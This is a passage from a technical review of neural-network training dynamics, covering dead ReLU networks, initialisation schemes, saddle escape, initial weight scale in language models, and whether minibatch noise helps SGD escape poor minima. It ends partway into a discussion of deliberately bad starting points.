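The standard initialisation for ReLU networks, proposed by He and co-authors, draws weights from a normal distribution centred on zero and often sets biases to zero. Lu and colleagues proposed an asymmetric version. For each neuron after the first layer, it picks one of the incoming weights or the bias at random and draws it from a distribution on positive numbers. Because activations from the previous layer are non-negative, a positive weight makes the neuron more likely to be active. The remaining weights are normal, with a scale chosen to stop signals from growing from layer to layer.

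Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on networks barely wide enough for their tasks, training each with Adam 1,000 times. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collapsed output.

| Target function | Layers | Width | Standard | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 10 | 2 | 93.6% | 40.3% |
| x sin(5x) | 10 | 2 | 91.9% | 29.2% |
| Step plus a small sine wave | 10 | 2 | 93.8% | 32.6% |
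| \|x₁ + x₂\| and \|x₁ − x₂\| | 20 | 4 | 76.8% | 9.6% |

For |x|, the share of runs that learned the function exactly rose from 2.2% to 37.3%, and the rest learned only part of it. The two methods differed only in their starting point, so this is direct evidence that initialisation decides whether such a network can learn.

Lu and colleagues estimated that 88% of the standard networks and 22% of the asymmetric ones were dead at the start. That leaves 5.6% of the standard runs and 18.3% of the asymmetric runs that started alive and died during training. Even with the better, asymmetric initialisation, nearly a quarter of the networks that started alive collapsed.

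The benefit of asymmetric initialisation disappears in wide networks. On images of handwritten digits, the two methods reached similar accuracy in a network with two layers and width 1,024, but the asymmetric one did better in a network with 50 layers of width 10. Even with asymmetric initialisation, the probability that a network starts out dead tends to one as depth grows at fixed width. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) found that a later asymmetric scheme by Singh and Sreejith made dead ReLU networks much less common but did not eliminate them.

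Positive biases are simpler than asymmetric initialisation but less effective in deep networks. In the 3/8 example, any positive bias prevents inactive neurons, because the neuron is on at x = 0. Lu and colleagues tried constant biases of 10 and 100 in deep, narrow networks. Both made dead starts less common, but asymmetric initialisation reduced them far more. A large bias makes the activations large, so a negative weighted sum in the next layer can still outweigh the bias. Lu and colleagues warn that large biases may also make signals explode. Orthogonal initialisation, another common method, hardly changed the probability of a dead start.

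### Remedies during training

*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) notes that better initialisation cannot revive a neuron that becomes inactive later. Its method keeps the ReLU's output but replaces the zero slope with the slope of a smooth function when computing gradients, so inactive neurons can still learn. This greatly reduced the number of inactive neurons in a repeat of Lu and colleagues' test with ten layers of width 2.

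Leaky ReLU changes the activation to multiply negative inputs by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. It has no flat piece, so the proof that inactive neurons stay inactive does not apply. With a slope of 0.01, however, the gradient on an inactive neuron's incoming weights and its minibatch noise are both 1% of an active neuron's, so recovery can be slow. Lu and colleagues also point out that alternative activations perform differently from task to task and typically have a parameter to tune.

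Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's values to have mean zero and unit variance over the batch. If it comes just before the ReLU and has no learned shift, every neuron is active for part of the batch unless its input is constant. According to Lu and colleagues, it increases the computation per update by 30%.

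## Deep networks started with badly scaled weights

An inactive ReLU neuron receives no gradient. In a deep network whose initial weights are too small, every neuron may receive a gradient, but it is too weak for training to make much progress. The gradient for each layer includes the weights of all the other layers as factors, so it becomes tiny when many layers have small weights.

### The wait near zero

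The simplest example is a chain of L weights, which multiplies its input by w₁w₂⋯w_L. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 and the chain should learn to multiply them by a positive number s. The loss is then ½(s − w₁w₂⋯w_L)². Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate equal to the remaining error, s − w₁w₂⋯w_L, times the product of the other weights. If all the weights start at the same value a, they stay equal, and

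da/dt = (s − a^L)a^(L−1).

The rate is zero at a = 0, so the all-zero setting is a critical point. With two weights, the loss near zero is about ½s² − s·w₁w₂, which curves downwards in the direction where both weights grow together, so zero is a strict saddle. With three or more weights, the first term that depends on the weights is a product of at least three of them, so every second derivative at zero vanishes. Zero is still a saddle, because the loss falls when the product is positive and rises when it is negative, but a degenerate one. The same is true of networks with full weight matrices. Theorems about escape from strict saddles therefore do not apply to these degenerate saddles.

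While a^L is much smaller than s, the equation reduces to da/dt ≈ s·a^(L−1). The time to grow from a₀ to 1 is then about ln(1/a₀)/s for two weights and

(a₀^−(L−2) − 1)/((L−2)s)

for three or more. The table gives this time for s = 1.

| Weights in the chain | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
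| 6 | 2,500 | 25 million | 250 billion |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the 5,000 time units for four weights correspond to 500,000 updates. The loss barely changes until the last 50 units, when the chain learns almost everything. After 4,950 units, a has grown from 0.01 to 0.1, but the chain's output is only 0.0001 of its target and the loss has fallen by 0.02%.

The calculation assumes that the product of the weights starts positive. If it starts negative, which happens for half of all random choices of sign, gradient flow first shrinks the weights. The smallest one then changes sign, making the product positive, and the weights grow. The wait is longer but still increases as the same power of the initial scale. The run can end at the saddle only if the smallest weights are exactly equal in size.

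### Only the small layers count

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extended this calculation to networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, where the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others start at ordinary scale. They proved that the time to leave the neighbourhood of the saddle does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like ε^−(r−2) for r = 3 or more. The total depth affects only the constant factor.

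For example, if two weights in a chain of four start at 0.01 and the other two at 1, the gradient for each small weight contains only one small factor. The wait is then about 4.6 time units, as in a chain of two weights, instead of the 5,000 when all four start at 0.01.

The proof relies on a balance between layers. In a chain, gradient flow changes every wᵢ² at the same rate, so the differences between the squared weights stay constant. The same holds for linear and ReLU networks without biases, with the squared length of each layer's weights in place of wᵢ². For a smooth activation σ, the difference between adjacent layers changes only through the term zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a neuron. For tanh this term is about −⅔z³ for small z, which is less than a millionth at z = 0.01. Small layers therefore stay nearly balanced as they grow, and the network behaves much like a single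 chain during its first escape.

The wait also depends on the data, and is inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the average of label times input, which measures how strongly labels and inputs correlate. If the label is |x| and the inputs are symmetric around zero, Γ is zero and the theory does not apply, because a network with weights near zero is almost linear and cannot pick up such a target.

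For each r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese estimated the unknown constant from runs at the smallest initial scale and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched simulated gradient flow. With r = 4, the constant changed by less than 10% over a fivefold range of ε, and the change was almost the same for tanh, GELU and SiLU. With images as inputs, a constant calibrated on handwritten digits gave accurate predictions for CIFAR-10, including when the targets came from the class labels.

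Targets made of several features were a stricter test, because the features' contributions to Γ can cancel each other out. Measures that summed the features' strengths but ignored their directions gave predicted escape times that were off by 38–49%, compared with less than 1% for Γ.

The theorem covers networks with one output and squared loss, and it assumes that the initial network already correlates positively with the target. Flipping the sign of the last layer reverses this correlation, so a symmetric random initialisation meets the condition about half the time. The proof doesn't cover ReLU because ReLU has a kink at zero.

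### From one saddle to the next

Training can stall again after the weights leave zero. A linear network learns a target matrix one singular value at a time, and near zero a stronger mode grows faster. In a two-layer linear network with initial weights of 0.01, a mode of strength 2 takes about 2.3 time units to emerge and a mode of strength 1 takes about 4.6. With four layers, the times are about 2,500 and 5,000. Between the two times, the loss plateaus because the network has fit the first mode but has hardly begun to learn the second.

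Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) showed that it also occurs in ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks. At each saddle, the network computes a function that a narrower network could compute. A linear network gains one rank at a time, a ReLU network gains kinks, and a self-attention model gains attention heads. Between saddles, the weights stay close to an invariant set on which some units are zero, identical or otherwise redundant.

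In two-layer linear networks, the stages come from the data, because different directions grow at different rates and the weights become low-rank. In networks whose units depend quadratically on their incoming weights, the stages come from the random initial weights. Such a unit grows roughly like da/dt = a², so small initial differences widen. If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 after 99 time units, while the second is only at 0.08. The network then uses one unit while the rest stay near zero, so its weights are sparse.

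Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and invariant sets exist for a general class of architectures. Their explanation of how training moves between them is partly heuristic and focuses on two-layer networks. It also covers gradient flow, which leaves open whether minibatch noise would shorten the plateaus or change the sequence.

### What noise adds

Suppose SGD trains the four-weight chain on one example (x, y) at a time, and every weight has the same small value a. Each update adds about ηxy·a³ to every weight, so the noise shrinks in proportion to a³, just as the average gradient does. Each update therefore lowers 1/(2a²) by about ηxy, however small a is.

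In a run that starts at a = 0.01, this quantity must fall from 5,000 to about ½. If xy has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and η is 0.01, this takes about 500,000 updates. The random parts of those updates add up to roughly 0.01 × √500,000 ≈ 7, so noise changes an escape time of 5,000 units by about 7 units, or 0.14%. In a chain of two weights, noise can matter more, and at a high learning rate it can hold the run at zero, as at other Type-II saddles.

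*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact covariance of the gradient noise for linear networks with Gaussian inputs. Every entry contains the weights of other layers as factors, so in a network with two or more layers the covariance is zero when all the weights are zero.

They then followed a single mode with target strength s. Let w be the strength the network has learned so far. If the layers are balanced and the modes do not mix, the average gradient makes w grow at the rate L(s − w)w^(2(L−1)/L), which is the chain's equation rewritten for w = a^L. The noise in w has variance per unit time

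(η/β)L²(2(s − w)² + σ²)w^(4(L−1)/L),

where β is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the label errors. Without label errors, this is largest at w = 2(L−1)s/(3L−2). For four layers, the noise therefore peaks when the network has already learned 60% of the mode. During the plateau, when a push would be useful, there is almost none.

In experiments with a six-layer linear network and a target with five modes, SGD and gradient descent learned the modes in the same order, strongest first, but SGD took longer. If noise drove the escape, one would expect SGD to be faster. The scalar calculation gives no reason for a large delay either, but real weight matrices have noise in many directions that a scalar chain lacks.

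The continuous model used in the theory does not reliably predict how long learning takes. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 time units to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous process took about 30. Both learned the modes in the same order, even though the layers were not exactly balanced and the modes mixed.

Rawal and DeWeese also trained nonlinear networks on image data with full-batch gradient descent and with minibatch SGD. Their gradient-flow predictions held in both cases, but they left a theory of SGD noise as an open problem.

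Noise that does not depend on the weights could, by contrast, shorten the wait. If a single random jump in the right direction moved the weights in the four-weight chain from 0.01 to 0.1, the remaining wait would fall from 5,000 units to 50, as if training had started again with larger weights.

### Choosing the scale

Practitioners knew long before these theories that the initial scale matters. Reed and Marks (1999) report in *Neural Smithing* that many studies found an intermediate range of initial weights worked best. Very small weights made it hard for training to leave the all-zero setting, where gradients are small, and very large weights pushed sigmoid neurons into the flat parts of their activation function, where gradients are also small.

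Wessels and Barnard (1992), in *Avoiding false local minima by proper initialization of connections*, traced local minima to defects in the network. Reed and Marks describe these defects as neurons whose decision boundary had drifted away from the data, neurons that duplicated one another, and regions of the input space where no neuron was active.

Their initialisation placed every neuron's boundary inside the data, gave the boundaries many different orientations, and ensured that each region had an active neuron. Each neuron's transition from off to on covered about a fifth of the input space. All outgoing weights started at the same value, such as 0.25. The method, which set the arrangement of the neurons as well as the size of the weights, made local minima less likely on several test problems. This is early evidence that good initialisation helps small networks avoid bad minima.

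For deep networks, the more urgent problem was getting training started at all. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why gradient descent from a random start did so badly in these networks, and proposed an initialisation scheme that made convergence substantially faster. The scheme, often called Xavier initialisation, chooses the weight variance so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The forward version sets the variance to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron.

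The derivation assumes linear activations. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, repeated it for ReLU. Let y be the input to a neuron, computed as a weighted sum of n activations x from the layer below. If the weights are independent with mean zero and the biases are zero, then

Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E[x²].

The layer below computes x from a value y′ that is distributed symmetrically around zero. ReLU sets negative values of y′ to zero, so E[x²] = ½Var(y′). Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½n·Var(w).

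With a weight variance of 1/n, this factor is ½. Thirty such layers shrink the signal's second moment by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, and its typical size by a factor of about 33,000. With a variance of 2/n, the factor is 1 and the signal keeps its size. The same calculation applies to gradients passing back through the network. A layer's weight gradient is the product of the signal from below and the error signal from above, so it contains the weights of the other 29 layers. With 1/n, the gradient in every layer is therefore about 23,000 times smaller than with 2/n.

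The scale need not be exact. If the weights in 30 layers are all 10% too large, the second moment grows by a factor of about 300, and if they are 10% too small, it shrinks by a factor of about 550. The 1/n rule makes the weights about 29% too small for ReLU, an error that is tolerable in a shallow network but not in a deep one.

### The 30-layer comparison

Kaiming He and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a network with 22 layers, both rules worked, though error began to fall earlier with 2/n. In a network with 30 layers, the 2/n run converged while the 1/n run stalled, and extra training did not help. They confirmed that the gradients in the stalled run were vanishingly small.

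The chain gives a rough idea of why eight extra layers made such a difference. If each layer passes on 0.71 of the signal, as with the 1/n rule, the formula gives a wait of about 50 time units for 22 weights and about 590 for 30. The chain ignores layer width, so these figures are useful only for comparison.

Many networks of the time drew all their initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, and those with more than about eight convolutional layers had trouble converging. To explain this, He and colleagues calculated that in one ten-layer network, a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 17,000 between the last convolutional layer and the second. The usual workaround had been to train a shallower network first and copy its weights into the deeper one.

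### Stalled or caught

The stalled network's gradients were tiny because its signals were tiny, and a network in that state can have a descending direction close by, so the stall is not evidence of a suboptimal minimum. The experiment also does not show that the 2/n rule leads training to better minima. On a 14-layer network where both rules worked, He and colleagues saw no clear difference in accuracy. Top-1 error (the share of images whose first guess is wrong) was 33.82% with 2/n and 33.90% with 1/n.

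Two observations help distinguish a network stalled by weights near zero from one stuck at an isolated minimum. A classifier with weights near zero gives almost the same output for every input, so with 1,000 equally common classes its loss stays near ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. Enlarging its weights shortens the time before its loss falls, whereas at an isolated minimum the same change would raise the loss. In the four-weight chain, multiplying all the weights by 10 cuts that time a hundredfold.

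A network with an entire inactive hidden layer also gives a constant output, but neither longer training nor larger weights will reactivate the layer. Plateaus between saddles are the hardest to recognise because the network has learned something and its loss lies between those of the constant prediction and the final fit, as it would at a suboptimal minimum.

### What changed after 2015

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), Xiao and co-authors trained networks with 10,000 layers in 2018 by choosing the initial weights carefully, without changing the architecture. Most modern networks instead use designs that make training less sensitive to the initial weights.

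With residual connections, a block of layers with zero weights passes its input on unchanged. In the scalar version, the chain multiplies its input by (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)⋯(1 + a_L), and at zero weights the gradient for each weight is the whole remaining error, regardless of depth. Blocks usually contain two weight matrices in a row, so the factors become 1 + bᵢcᵢ. The gradient for bᵢ then has cᵢ as a factor, but not the weights of the other blocks. Zero is a strict saddle, and the time to escape it from weights of size ε grows only like log(1/ε).

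Normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size, usually for each example or each batch, so the signal no longer dies out with depth. If normalisation follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by a constant c leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the gradient with respect to those weights by c. Weights that are ten times smaller therefore receive gradients ten times larger. Plain SGD then changes them by a hundred times as much relative to their size, so the first updates can be too large.

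Width also affects the right learning rate. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. If the changes to a neuron's n incoming weights all push its input in the same direction, the total change grows in proportion to n. Schemes such as maximal update parametrisation therefore scale the learning rate of hidden layers in proportion to 1/n, and also set the initial weight scale for each type of layer. The aim is for each layer to learn at a similar speed at every width, so that settings tuned on a small model carry over to a large one.

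### Initial scale in language models

These changes have made networks failing to start training less of a concern, but the initial scale still affects how well large models train. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters from weights with standard deviation d^−γ, where d is the layer's input width. They compared the conventional γ = ½ with γ = 1, which reduces the standard deviation from 0.022 to 0.0005 for a width of 2,048.

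The smaller initial weights gave lower validation loss at every model size, but the gain shrank from about 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. Hang and colleagues found two causes of this shrinkage in the architecture. One was the normalisation, which divides activations by √(v + 10⁻⁵), where v is their mean square and the constant prevents division by zero. At γ = 1 and a width of 2,048, v is only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ at the start, so the constant dominates and the normalised signal is about 6.5 times too small. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹² lowered the largest model's loss by about 0.038 at γ = 1 and by 0.001 at γ = ½.

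The second cause was the attention sink, language models' tendency to direct much of their attention to the first token. Small initial weights made it stronger. Adding a learned gate to the output of each attention head weakened the sink and lowered the loss by a further 0.047 at γ = 1, compared with 0.004 at γ = ½. With both changes, the advantage of small initial weights persisted as the models grew. Hang and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to making the model 79% larger. In the largest model, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 25.0%. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, showed the same pattern.

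Still smaller weights made training worse. Hang and colleagues calculate that the combined contribution of all the blocks, relative to the embedded input, starts at about d^(1−γ). At γ = 1 the two are about equal. Above γ = 1 the blocks contribute too little, and the network starts out close to a function that copies its input. Residual connections keep γ = 1 from being disastrous because the wait grows only like log(1/ε), so moving from γ = ½ to γ = 1 at a width of 2,048 doubles it. The same change would make the wait of a four-weight chain about 2,000 times longer.

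Early in training at γ = 1, the rows of the weight matrices also lined up along a few shared directions, and the effective rank of the matrices fell sharply. The rank rose again as the rows spread out without intervention. There was no such phase at γ = ½. The early alignment resembles the first stage of saddle-to-saddle learning. The rows were aligned but not identical, so the result does not show that identical rows would have separated.

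Hang and colleagues report one peak learning rate for each model size. It fell from 0.0006 at a width of 768 to 0.0002 at a width of 2,048, which is close to the 1/n rule. They do not report tuning the learning rate separately for each initial scale, so part of the gain could come from a rate that happened to suit the smaller weights.

The effect of learning-rate warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first updates, depends on the initial scale of the weights. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared initial standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.006, the value used by DeepSeek, in a model with 210 million parameters. The smaller initialisation benefited from a long warmup and performed significantly worse with a very short one. Larger batches narrowed the gap for short warmups. Less minibatch noise therefore seemed to help the smaller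 initialisation, although batch size can affect training in other ways too.

Training appears to erase some of the initial scale of the weights. Han (2025), in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the attention weights in a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2 and found that their spread settled into a narrow band that depended on the layer. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found recurring layer-by-layer patterns in the weights of trained GPT-2-style models, despite differences in size, language and training text. The paper uses these patterns to design starting weights for new models.

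Starting weights can also matter because of what they already encode. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) trained models to forecast time series, starting either from a language model's weights or from random weights. The randomly initialised models began learning without trouble, but they levelled off early at a higher validation loss, while the pretrained models were still improving when training ended. Making the randomly initialised models larger did not help. This looks more like getting stuck during training than failing to start, but validation loss also reflects how well a model generalises. A randomly initialised model could reach an equally low training loss and still forecast worse, so the gap does not establish that those runs ended in suboptimal minima.

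## Image classifiers trained with and without minibatch noise

If SGD relies on minibatch noise to leave suboptimal minima, training with the exact gradient should end at a higher training loss. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers trained with and without this noise, mainly to study how well the networks classify new images.

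### Full-batch training on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 from a standard random initialisation. Their SGD baseline used 128 images per update, so 300 passes through the data gave 117,000 updates. Full-batch gradient descent uses all 50,000 images per update, so 300 passes give only 300 updates. They computed batch normalisation over fixed blocks of 128 images so that it added no randomness.

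Full-batch training did badly with SGD's settings. Training for ten times as many passes and raising the learning rate slowly at the start improved it, but the loss still spiked occasionally because gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature is too high for the learning rate. The next change was therefore to clip the gradient, shrinking it to a length of 0.25 whenever it was longer.

The last stage replaced an effect of the noise with a penalty. For a small learning rate η, SGD approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradients. This average equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch gradients, so SGD slightly favours parameters where the minibatch gradients are similar. Geiping and colleagues added the penalty explicitly to the loss, computing it over the fixed blocks. They also doubled the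 learning rate, which helped only when the penalty was present.

| Training | Updates | Training loss | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.7% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.4% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.4% |
| Longer training and clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.9% |
| Longer training, clipping and penalty | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.5% |

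Clipping and longer training were enough to match SGD's training loss, with 39 times fewer updates. Adding the penalty then hardly changed the training loss but closed most of the remaining gap in accuracy. Computing the penalty over blocks of 32 images instead of 128 raised the accuracy to 95.7%, the same as SGD's. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already has the penalty's effect. The same recipe matched or beat SGD in two larger ResNets and a DenseNet. In VGG-16, with looser clipping, it came within about half a percentage point of SGD.

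These runs were still partly random because crops and flips changed the training images on every pass. Without this augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.2% accuracy, while SGD reached 84.3% at its default learning rate and 90.1% after tuning. Geiping and colleagues then made ten augmented copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. On this larger data set, fully deterministic training reached 95.1% and SGD 95.2%.

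### Whether these runs needed to escape

If training without minibatch noise starts from ordinary random weights and reaches the same training loss as SGD, it has not stopped at a suboptimal minimum that it would need noise to escape. So in these classifiers, either training avoids such minima or the exact gradient is enough to get past them. Geiping and colleagues similarly note that in the literature, specialised methods can find suboptimal minima in modern networks, but gradient descent from a standard initialisation does not.

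The result does not hold for every network. Many of Martinelli and colleagues' noiseless runs in small networks without biases ended at suboptimal minima. A ResNet-18, with its ten outputs and residual connections, is less prone to such minima.

Full-batch gradient descent at a large learning rate also differs from gradient flow. Its instability can push it out of a narrow minimum even without noise. The experiment shows that minibatch noise is unnecessary, but it does not show whether an infinitesimally small learning rate would have done as well.

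*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a contrary result and concludes that noise is critical. Full-batch training reached only 32.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 85.5% for batches of 32, and it fitted the training data poorly. However, Geiping and colleagues' first full-batch run also fitted its data poorly, and they fixed this without adding noise. Too few updates or an unsuitable learning rate could explain both failures. The 2026 paper's other comparison is cleaner because batches of 32 and 2,048 both reached 100% training accuracy. The smaller batches did 2.25 percentage points better on new images.

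Noise can also keep the training loss from falling. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million updates at fixed learning rates. The loss of a network with 8 channels, too small to fit all the images, levelled off at a higher value when the learning rate was higher. A network with 64 channels did the same at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its loss kept falling towards zero. The larger network can fit every image, so its gradient noise fades near the optimum, but the smaller network's noise persists there.

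### Batch size in language models

In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) asked whether large-batch SGD gets stuck when training language models or is only slow. They trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of text. At 512 tokens per sequence, that is about 40,000 updates with batches of 64 sequences and 2,500 with batches of 1,024. SGD with momentum matched the optimiser Adam at small batch sizes and fell behind as the batches grew.

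They then varied the number of updates separately, from 2,500 to 160,000. Large-batch SGD kept improving with more updates and could eventually match Adam, so the large-batch runs were slow. SGD gained little per update from the more accurate gradient of a large batch, whereas Adam gained a lot. At a batch size of 16, SGD beat Adam on a billion-parameter model after 850,000 updates.

Srećković and colleagues also cite experiments by Kunstner and co-authors, who found that Adam can reach lower losses than SGD in the same time even in full-batch training, and that its advantage grows as the noise vanishes. It is therefore hard to attribute SGD's poor large-batch results to a lack of noise, since Adam does well with the same reduction in noise.

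In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to images, genomes and graphs. They compared the final training losses of Adam and SGD after tuning the learning rate and momentum of both. For a fixed number of training samples, the advantage shifted from SGD to Adam as the batch size grew, and for images the shift came at much larger batches. In a language model with 50 million parameters and batches of 1,024, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's.

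The gap shrank in networks that could approach zero training loss over many passes, but it persisted in language models trained for less than one pass over their data. In this design, larger batches reduce both the noise and the number of updates, so the shift does not isolate the effect of noise. The shift does show that an optimiser can finish well above an attainable loss simply because training ended too soon.

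### Smoothing the loss

Two runs with the same training loss may still have reached different solutions, and much of the case for noise as exploration concerns this choice. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, explain how noise could steer a run past narrow minima. Suppose SGD is at x on a loss f, and let y = x − η∇f(x) be the point that the exact gradient would reach. With gradient noise ω, SGD lands at y − ηω instead. Applying the exact gradient step from there gives the next value of y, which is on average

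y − η∇g(y), where g(y) = E[f(y − ηω)].

On average, the y values therefore follow gradient descent on g, a version of f blurred by the noise. Minima of f much narrower than the typical random displacement ηω disappear from g.

For example, f(x) = ½x² + 0.1cos(10x) has its two best minima near ±0.29 and two suboptimal ones near ±0.84. If ηω is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, blurring shrinks the cosine term by a factor of e^4.5, or about 90. The blurred loss then curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum at zero, between the two best minima of f.

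Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires the downhill direction of g to point towards a target x* from everywhere, with a steeper slope towards x* at greater distances. If the learning rate η is also small enough, SGD gets close to x* with probability at least one half and stays close for a long time. It settles at a squared distance from x* proportional to η and to the square of the largest possible noise. The target need not be the global minimum of f.

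An experiment on a spiky function of one variable illustrated the trade-off between too little and too much noise, with 100 random starts for each noise level. Gradient descent stopped at many different minima, and weak noise still left some runs in bad ones. Moderate noise brought every run into a region around the best solution, while strong noise produced little more than a random walk. Restarting from the region around the best solution with smaller steps brought the runs closer to it.

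Smoothing also gives another view of non-attracting regions. Consider x²(1−y²) again, with independent noise in each coordinate that displaces the run by s on average per step. More precisely, let s be the standard deviation of the displacement. The blurred loss is then

(x² + s²)(1 − y² − s²).

On the line x = 0, f is flat, but the blurred loss falls as |y| grows, so the noise creates a gentle slope towards the exits. If every example's loss is instead a multiple of x²(1−y²), s is zero on the line and the slope vanishes. Smoothing therefore helps a run leave a flat set only if the noise acts across the set, which is also the condition for escape by a random walk.

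A blurred loss can also lead training to a minimum with higher training loss. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) compares SGD with gradient descent on a loss with two parameters. One minimum is deeper and broader but fits only chance features of the training sample. SGD settled in the shallower minimum, where gradients varied less between examples and the solution generalised better.

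### Crossing barriers between valleys

Smoothing removes only minima that are narrow compared with the random steps. To leave a wider minimum, a run has to cross a barrier, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the noise strength.

Minibatch noise makes flat valleys especially hard to leave, because it weakens as the curvature falls. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) reports that within a fully connected layer, the variance of the noise along a weight grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. A direction with a tenth of the curvature therefore receives between a tenth and a hundredth of the noise variance.

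Suppose two valleys have equally high barriers, one has half the curvature of the other, and the noise is proportional to curvature. If the exponent in the waiting time is 5 for the sharper valley, it is 10 for the flatter one. The classical estimate then gives a wait about 200 times longer in the flatter valley, so a run that can cross in both directions spends most of its time there.

### Early hopping, then freezing

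Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured when this movement between valleys happens in training. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50. At many points during the run, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each copy should descend into the valley the SGD run occupied when the copy was made.

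Copies from early in training ended at solutions with higher test loss and higher curvature. Later copies ended at progressively flatter solutions, until the endpoints stopped changing much. To compare two endpoints, Yang and colleagues divided the number of test images that both networks misclassified by the number that at least one of them misclassified. Unlike the distance between weights, this measure does not depend on the order of the neurons. They define the freezing time as the earliest point after which all the endpoints are highly similar. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than the point when the network first classified every training image correctly.

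Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement for learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per combination, all from the same initial weights. Freezing came later when the ratio of learning rate to batch size was higher, with time measured as the learning rate times the number of updates. Runs with stronger noise also ended farther apart and in flatter regions of the loss. Test accuracy differed little between settings in this easy task, although the best accuracy among the 20 runs rose with stronger noise.

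They explain the pattern with a two-parameter loss. As training progresses along one parameter, a single valley splits into a sharp branch and a flat one of equal depth. The barrier between the branches rises and both branches flatten, so runs cross between them less often and eventually stop crossing. In 2,000 simulated runs per setting, half starting on each side, stronger noise delayed the last crossing and raised the share of runs that ended in the flat branch.

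At any fixed stage of training, however, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat branch. Suppose the flat branch is twice as flat as the other, and the exponents in the waiting times are 4 and 2. Yang and colleagues' formula then puts about 91% of runs in the flat branch, compared with 67% if the noise were equally strong in both. Doubling the noise halves the exponents and lowers the share to about 82%. Stronger noise helps in the end because it keeps the runs moving until a later stage, when the branches differ more.

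The network experiment is weaker evidence of barrier crossing than the model is. Early in training, when the loss is still high, a run may not have entered any valley. The endpoint of a noiseless copy can then change simply because the SGD run has drifted from one downhill route to another. Yang and colleagues found barriers on the straight lines between the final solutions of different runs, but a curved path may avoid them.

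All of these final solutions had zero training error. The experiment therefore concerns which good fit SGD selects, and it gives no example of noise helping a run escape a high training loss. The freezing is relevant to escape because noise becomes less able to move a run as training goes on. A run that reaches a bad flat region late in training would be less likely to leave it than one that reaches it early.

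### Starting from a network that fits random labels

The starting point limits which solutions minibatch noise can steer SGD towards. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, designed starting points to lead SGD to a poor solution. They made several copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the correct labels.

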